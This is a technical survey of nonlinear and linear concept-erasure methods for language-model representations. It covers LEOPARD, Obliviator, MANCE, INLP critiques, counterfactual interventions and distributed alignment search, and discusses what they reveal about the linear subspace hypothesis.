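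| Kernel used to erase | Identical kernel | Polynomial | RBF | Laplace | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 54 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 55 | 97 |
| RBF | 69 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 59 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 97 |

The nonlinear erasers protected against the exact classifier they were built for, though some did so only partly, and they protected against almost no other nonlinear classifier. They did little damage to the representations. Correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396, and when the researchers used an RBF kernel to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, profession accuracy fell from 76.9 to 74.2 per cent.

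The failure occurs partly because different kernels, and different settings of the same kernel, give a classifier different features. Suppose a coordinate $x$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability in class 0. In class 1, it is $0$ with probability $3/4$, and $-2$ or $2$ with probability $1/8$ each. In both classes, the average of $x$ is 0 and the average of $x^2$ is 1, so by the rule for polynomial predictors given earlier, no quadratic classifier can have a lower convex loss than a constant guess. But $|x|$ is always 1 in class 0 and never 1 in class 1, so a small neural network can separate the classes without error.

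This can't be the whole explanation, because the RBF kernel has enough features to determine a distribution completely. If the edited vectors of both classes had the same average RBF features, their distributions would be identical and no classifier could tell them apart. The method of Ravfogel and colleagues doesn't make these averages equal, because it deletes one direction from an approximation of the features and then looks for vectors that roughly match the edited features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) add in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in the feature space stops only classifiers that are linear in that space, so a nonlinear one can still find patterns in the edited features. Newer erasers therefore edit the vector first and apply the kernel to the result.

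### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keep the edit itself linear. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection $P$ that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and makes the two classes' distributions as similar as possible. It minimises the squared distance between the classes' average features after the projection,

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(PH)\mid C=0]-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(PH)\mid C=1]\,\big\|^2,$$

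where $\Phi$ comes from a mixture of five Gaussian kernels of different widths. With the raw coordinates as features, this would be the distance between the class means, which LEACE sets to zero. In practice the method struggles to remove strong linear signals, so the better version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first.

The table gives results for that version. The concept is gender in the first three rows and race, as indicated by dialect, for the tweets. Concept accuracy is how accurately a nonlinear classifier predicts the concept.

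| Data | Dimensions kept | Concept accuracy before and after (%) | Guessing (%) | Other information before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words | 125 of 300 | 100.0 → 51.8 | 50.0 | Similarity ratings: 0.70 → 0.64 |
| Biographies in BERT | 150 of 768 | 99.4 → 55.9 | 53.5 | Profession: 80.0% → 65.5% |
| Biographies in BERT | 50 of 768 | 99.4 → 54.1 | 53.5 | Profession: 80.0% → 54.1% |
| Tweets | 15 | 88.0 → 57.2 | 50.0 | Sentiment: 75.8% → 70.2% |

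These results bear on the linear subspace hypothesis because the eraser only deletes a linear subspace. The deleted subspace contained nearly all the gender information that the classifiers could find. But it had 175 of GloVe's 300 dimensions and more than 600 of BERT's 768, whereas the hypothesis, as Guerner and colleagues formulate it, allows only one dimension for a two-valued concept.

The true gender subspace could be smaller, because the optimisation may delete more dimensions than it has to. Gender correlates with profession, so some of the deleted dimensions may hold information about professions. Still, Saillenfest and Lemberger found that gender became steadily harder to recover as they kept fewer dimensions, which doesn't suggest a small subspace with a clear boundary.

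### Obliviator

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a sequence of small neural networks to edit the representation nonlinearly. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion to measure how much of a concept remains. The criterion is the sum of squared covariances between a smooth function of the edited vector and a smooth function of the label, taken over a complete set of such function pairs. With suitable kernels, the sum is zero only if the vector and the label are statistically independent.

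Each round has two steps:

1. Train a network to lower the vector's dependence on the unwanted concept while keeping its dependence on the original vector and, if labels are available, on a task such as predicting professions.
2. Find functions of the network's output that covary strongly with the information to keep and not at all with the unwanted concept, and use their values as the input to the next round.

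The researchers tested Obliviator on biographies and two sets of tweets, and took the best score from ten nonlinear classifiers. On all three datasets, Obliviator reduced that score to about the rate of always guessing the most common class, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above that rate. The last few points are the slowest to remove. For biographies in BERT, reducing the score from 60 per cent to chance took about two thirds of the eight-minute run.

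How much erasing one concept lowers accuracy on another depends heavily on how the two correlate. One experiment erased race from representations of tweets until accuracy at predicting race fell to 55 per cent. When each sentiment class had equal numbers of tweets in African-American and Standard American English, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets were in one dialect and 80 per cent of the sad ones in the other, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent.

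Accuracy on one task can also hide a large loss of other information. At one stage of an erasure on fine-tuned BERT, accuracy was around 60 per cent for gender and 85 per cent for profession, but the representation had shrunk from 768 numbers to three. Three numbers may be enough to sort biographies by profession, but they can't hold much of the other information BERT encoded.

### MANCE

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) aims to limit this damage by keeping each edited vector close to vectors that the model produces on ordinary text. It trains a nonlinear classifier for the concept and computes, for each vector, the direction that most changes the classifier's output. It then finds the nearest unedited vectors and keeps mainly the part of that direction along which those neighbours vary. It moves the vector in the resulting direction by at most a tenth of the average distance to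 its neighbours. MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the classifier every eight rounds.

The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. The researchers tested it on the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentage accuracy of a new nonlinear classifier. Sycophancy means going along with the user's views.

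| Concept erased | Most common class | After LEACE | After LEACE and the variance step | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety of a response | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

Nonlinear classifiers can often still find a concept in modern models after LEACE, but not always. For gender, their scores ranged from chance in one Gemma model to 88.9 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B.

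After LEACE, a nonlinear classifier could still predict sycophancy in most models. Deleting two more directions reduced its accuracy to chance in 12 of the 13, so the information it had been using was apparently in a three-dimensional linear subspace, of which LEACE had removed only one dimension. For gender and safety, removing three dimensions was not enough to reduce the classifier to chance.

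MANCE++ lowered accuracy on the one other concept tested in each dataset, such as profession when gender was erased, by an average of 1.4 points or less. When Avitan and colleagues allowed profession accuracy to fall by at most five points, MANCE++ reduced accuracy on gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so in none. A version without the restriction to neighbouring directions left 6 to 10 points of leakage on average across the three concepts, but it also used a different step-size rule. MANCE takes about eight minutes per concept and model, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

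### From a successful classifier to a nonlinear code

The success of Ravfogel and colleagues' nonlinear classifiers does not establish that embeddings encode gender nonlinearly, though they took it as concrete evidence of this. One reason is how they labelled the words. They took each word's gender from its position along the line from "she" to "he", so the label was a linear function of the vector, and a linear classifier could predict it with over 99 per cent accuracy before the erasure. The nonlinear classifiers' 97 per cent accuracy afterwards shows that the rest of the vector predicts where a word lies on that line. This would happen if, for example, many of the male-biased words were about sport and many of the female-biased ones about family. A nonlinear classifier can learn which topics go with which gender, even if the embedding stores only the topics.

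A flexible probe can compute a concept that the model never computed. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks. For part of speech, a control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be tag 7. The model can't have encoded these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo, an earlier language model, had low selectivity because they also learned the random tags well.

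The same check would be useful after an erasure. If a nonlinear probe predicts random tags from the edited vectors almost as well as it predicts part of speech, its success may come from identifying each word and memorising its tag. A large gap between the two accuracies would make memorisation a less likely explanation, though the probe could still be combining other linear features.

Control tasks can't settle how to interpret the GloVe results, because each word occurs only once and the test words are new to the classifier. Memorised tags wouldn't help with new words, so the classifier must have learned something general, such as the link between topics and gender. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measure how hard prediction is, using the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with a probe's help. For gender in GloVe, their best erasure raised this number from 0.1 to 30.4 kilobits.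 This measure can separate a concept that is easy to read from one that a probe has to work out. It can't show whether the probe is using a nonlinear encoding of the concept or a combination of linear encodings.

A better test of the hypothesis is to look for the smallest linear subspace whose deletion prevents nonlinear classifiers from recovering the concept. By that test, sycophancy looks linear in most of the models, though it takes up three dimensions instead of one. No one has found a small subspace that contains all the gender information in BERT.

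A classifier can also fail to detect information that is still present. When Akbari and colleagues tried to erase gender with a single four-layer network, neural-network classifiers did no better than chance on the output, but a kernel classifier with a narrow kernel scored about 80 per cent. The neural networks scored about as well after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so they had previously failed to learn to use information that was there.

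### Can a gentle edit defeat every classifier?

For some data, an edit can defeat every nonlinear classifier without badly damaging the representation, contrary to what Belrose and colleagues conjecture. In the earlier example with four points, LEACE left class 0 at $y=\pm1$ and class 1 at $y=\pm3$. Moving every point to $2$ or $-2$, whichever is nearer, makes the classes identical and keeps the sign of $y$. The average squared distance moved is 1, compared with 5 for deleting $y$. Such a small edit is possible here because we can see which points to merge.

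In a real representation with hundreds of dimensions, an eraser has to learn from a few thousand examples which vectors differ only in the concept. The conjecture is plausible there, and the losses from density matching and Obliviator are consistent with it. The small losses from MANCE++ seem to be evidence against it, but that evidence is limited. Avitan and colleagues tested each erasure of a language model with one kind of neural network, trained for at most 200 steps, and chose the best of the 60 rounds by its score on the test data. They note that these tests don't guarantee the concept is unrecoverable, and that they measured damage only to the concepts they had labelled.

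In many of the MANCE settings, the classifier's accuracy exactly equals the share of the most common class. This would happen if the classifier had learned to always predict that class, either because no information was left or because training stopped too early. Running the ten classifiers from the Obliviator study on MANCE's edited vectors would help distinguish these two explanations.

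## Whether removing a concept is a sound test of how a model uses it

Amnesic probing infers that a model was using a concept if the model gets worse after the concept is erased. This inference is sound only if the edit removes the concept and little else. Critics argue that common erasers leave some of the concept behind and remove too much other information, and that changing a concept's value is a better test than removing it. Their evidence is strong against INLP but much weaker against LEACE, and the alternatives also have problems.

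### Damage to a classifier that never used the concept

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) applied INLP to classifiers that didn't depend on the erased concept. They trained each "clean" classifier only on examples that shared one value of the concept, so erasing the concept should leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

They prove that INLP can fail even when the concept has its own coordinates that predict it perfectly. Many linear probes converge to the boundary with the widest margin, and a boundary that also uses correlated coordinates can have a wider margin than one that uses only the concept's own coordinates. In the following example, the sign of the first coordinate gives the classifier's task label, and the sign of the second gives the concept.

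| Vector | Share of data (%) | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 40 | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| (−1, −1) | 40 | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| (−1, 3) | 10 | (−2, 2) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| (1, −3) | 10 | (2, −2) | (1.6, −1.6) |

A probe that adds the two coordinates has a margin of 1.41, compared with 1 for a probe that uses only the second coordinate, so training selects the sum and INLP deletes the direction $(1,1)$. A clean classifier that uses only the first coordinate can then no longer distinguish the top two rows, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 60 per cent. The concept can still be recovered from the bottom two rows, and a second round of INLP would delete everything that is left.

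Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier's accuracy to chance. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that these classifiers used the concept.

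Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In one artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80 per cent of the examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop around the seventh round of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure. INLP had mixed the two kinds of information and made a classifier that hadn't depended on sentence length depend on it.

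Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on probes has these problems. LEACE doesn't train a probe, but correlation can affect its results too. In the example above, the clean classifier still gets every answer right after LEACE, but the size of the first coordinate is now 0.4 or 1.6, depending on whether the two labels agree. If the classifier turns this coordinate into a probability with the logistic function, its average cross-entropy rises from 0.31 to 0.45. A researcher measuring loss would then see an effect from removing a concept that the classifier never used. Deleting random directions is a poor control for this, because random directions rarely correlate with the task. This is another reason concept scrubbing may overstate how much models rely on part of speech.

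### Changing the value instead

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares erasers with counterfactual interventions, which change a concept's value. The researchers studied subject-verb agreement in BERT, which chose the right form of a masked verb 98.62 per cent of the time. After "the boy with the keys", for example, the right form is "locks" rather than "lock". They edited the subject's number in the masked verb's representation. They also checked whether the edit disturbed information about the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys", when that noun was not the subject.

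To evaluate the edits, they used *validation probes*, which they had trained on unedited representations. They trained these probes on separate data, sampled so that the two nouns' numbers were independent, which avoids the correlation that Kumar and colleagues warn about. They defined three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- *Completeness* is how close the probe's prediction for the edited concept comes to the intended one. The intended prediction is certainty about the new value after a change, and equal probabilities for all values after a removal.
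- *Selectivity* is how little the edit changes the probe's prediction for the other property.
- *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

If the probe gives "plural" probability $p$, the completeness of a removal is $1-2|p-\tfrac12|$, and the completeness of a change to plural is $p$.

One of the counterfactual methods, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers as INLP. It deletes their directions, then adds a component along each one on the side of the desired value. If positive scores mean "plural", the edit is in essence

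$$h'=Ph+\alpha\sum_{w}s\,|w\cdot h|\,w,$$

where $P$ is INLP's projection, $w$ runs over the classifiers' directions, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $s$ is $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular. Three other methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, come from research on adversarial attacks. They train a nonlinear probe and then change every coordinate by at most a small amount, so that the probe predicts the other value. The table gives the results in BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

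| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear change | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear change | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear change | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear change | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

After INLP, the probe still gave either singular or plural an average probability of about 83 per cent. AlterRep's edit was complete, and at most of the strengths tested it made BERT predict the wrong verb form almost every time.

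The nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that the information BERT needs for this task may be encoded nonlinearly at first and more linearly later, though they say their results neither confirm nor refute the linear representation hypothesis.

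The evidence for this suggestion is thin. An attack designed to mislead one nonlinear probe may also mislead another, whether or not it changes what BERT computes. In the last layer, the nonlinear edits had to be stronger than their most reliable settings to harm BERT's verb choices as much as AlterRep did. The researchers didn't test how edits in earlier layers affect those choices.

### A noun without number

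Canby and colleagues argue that the problem is removal, rather than INLP or RLACE in particular. Changing "boy" to plural corresponds to a real sentence, the one with "boys", but removing number does not, because no English noun lacks number altogether. Validation probes are trained only on real sentences, so their training data contains no examples of a representation without number.

Some phrases come close to being neutral about grammatical number. "The sheep near the gate", for example, could be singular or plural until the verb appears. One could check whether a validation probe gives singular and plural roughly equal probabilities for such phrases. If it does, but remains confident after an erasure, the erasure hasn't produced the neutral representation that the test requires.

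The comparison also makes removal harder than change. A change is complete if it moves the representation any distance past the probe's boundary, while a removal has to put it exactly on the boundary. Suppose one coordinate is 4 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones, and a validation probe has its boundary at 5. INLP sets the coordinate to 0 for every subject, regardless of where the boundary is. The probe then predicts "singular" with near certainty every time, so completeness is close to 0, even though the coordinate no longer carries any information about number. LEACE instead sets the coordinate to its average for every subject. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the average is 5 and completeness is 1.

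Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE, so their results don't show that removal fails in general. About 70 per cent of the subjects in their data were singular, so a probe that gave every subject a 70 per cent probability of being singular would have a completeness of 0.60. INLP's 0.33 is well below that, so either information about grammatical number remained or the edit moved representations to places where the probe's predictions were unjustifiably confident. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, but training a new probe could.

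A fixed probe is suitable for testing whether BERT uses a concept, because the rest of BERT is also fixed and can't adapt to the edited representation as a new probe can. But the linear subspace hypothesis is about whether information remains. Testing that requires probes trained after the edit and, because of leakage on unseen data, tested on new examples. The low completeness of INLP and RLACE is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

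### Damping a direction and deleting it

An edit can also rate as highly complete under a fixed probe without removing any information. Suppose a probe's score is $4$ for plural subjects and $-4$ for singular ones, which corresponds to 98 per cent confidence. If an edit shrinks these scores to $0.4$ and $-0.4$, the probe's confidence drops to 60 per cent and the edit's completeness is 0.80. But a new probe with weights ten times as large would recover the original scores exactly.

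The filter in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, which shrinks directions in which representations vary strongly, is an invertible edit. Such an edit, with matrix $A$ and centre $m$, maps a vector $h$ to $h'=m+A(h-m)$. A new probe with weights $(A^{-1})^{\top}w$ and a suitable offset can then reproduce any score $w\cdot h+b$ from before the edit. A projection has no inverse, so no new weights can undo it.

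Unlike the filter, deletion lowers the average accuracy of new probes. Deleting one dimension with LEACE lowered it from 0.893 to 0.663, and deleting 20 with INLP lowered it to 0.669. Deleting one random dimension left it at 0.893, and deleting 20 random dimensions left it at 0.891.

The researchers steered text generation by combining the filter with a gain of 2, so a direction that the filter shrank to 0.9 times its original size ended up at 1.8 times that size. In all 21 combinations of model and target behaviour, the complete edit enlarged every direction by a factor of at least 1.66, so it suppressed none of them. Leaving out the filter but keeping the gain changed 285 of 480 responses, without a consistent effect on the target behaviour. The researchers generated no text after LEACE or INLP, so their results don't show whether deletion would have worked better.

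### Swapping learned subspaces

*Distributed alignment search* avoids both hand-made values and probes. It starts from a proposed algorithm with a variable, such as "the subject is plural", and looks for the part of the representation that plays the role of that variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which works as follows:

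1. Take two inputs, a base such as "The key next to the counter" and a source such as "The keys next to the counter".
2. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if its variable had the source's value. Here the verb should change from "is" to "are".
3. Rotate both representations, replace the first few coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the model, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the model's outputs match the algorithm's. The model's own weights stay fixed.
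5. Measure how often the outputs match on new pairs. This share is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Lee and colleagues write the swap as

$$h_{\text{new}}=R^{\top}\big[(I-\Pi)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+\Pi\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $R$ is the learned rotation and $\Pi$ selects the coordinates to swap. The researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

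The swapped value always comes from a real sentence, which answers the objection about nouns without number. The search also uses the model's outputs rather than a probe. But like successful steering, a successful swap doesn't show that the subspace holds all the information about the concept, or settle what the subspace represents. In the original study, the method found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, a relation between the meanings of words, but the representation could then be broken down into the identities of the words. Part of speech poses the same difficulty, because a network can look it up from the word.

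### Why the search needs a restriction

A rotation can find only linear subspaces, so using one to test the linear view assumes part of what the test should establish. A more flexible, nonlinear map could replace the rotation, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network that solves the same task, under fairly mild assumptions. The most important are that different inputs have different representations at every layer, and that for each output, some representation produces it.

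An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own representation, the map can place a label for the base input in one set of coordinates and the variable's value in another. Swapping the values usually creates a combination that no real input has. The map can send this combination to any representation that produces the required output, so matching that output gives no information about how the network computes.

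The experiments show that training can find such maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences in which one person gives something to another. The model has to name the recipient, and the proposed variable is the order in which the names recur. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights. The map could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy roughly tracked its performance on the task.

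One safeguard is to test the map on different kinds of input. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is independent reason to think the concept is linear. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has found a principled way to do this. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the close match between linear maps and the model's performance supports the linear view, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

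This leaves a circularity, because a linear swap may fail either when the variable is encoded nonlinearly or when it is absent. A successful nonlinear swap doesn't settle the question, since the map itself may have computed the variable. Linear probes have a similar limitation because, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) notes, using them presupposes the linear subspace hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable nonlinearly. But it also observes that most of this research assumes linear maps, so the absence of nonlinear examples is weak evidence that none exist.

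### Linear swaps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative but doesn't rule out false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable that no competent English model should have, one that makes verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones. They found a linear map in Pythia-1b whose swaps had this effect.

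Two coordinates are enough to show how this can happen. Let the first be $-1$ for "man" and $1$ for "woman", and suppose that the model ignores it when it chooses a verb. Let the second determine the verb's number, with negative values for singular and positive ones for plural. Both subjects are singular, so their representations are $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. A general linear map can read one direction and write along another. For example, it can read $x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, which differs by 2 between the two subjects, and write each unit of difference as $(0,2)$. Swapping the value for "woman" into "man" then gives

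$$(-1,-1)+2\,(0,2)=(-1,3),$$

and the verb becomes plural. The swap has connected gender to a direction that controls number, although the model itself never makes this connection. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so here it could raise the second coordinate by at most 1, just to the boundary. With a larger gap between the genders, a rotation would work too.

A more plausible variable had the same problem. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might represent whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions found one, and swaps made with it could change the tens digit as the algorithm predicted. However, the direction that separated problems with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For subject number,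 a genuine variable, the two directions lined up.

The researchers then deleted the two dimensions. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.12 per cent after deleting random dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss, but the more likely explanation is that Llama hardly uses these dimensions to add. Without the removal experiment, the swap would have suggested that they were essential.
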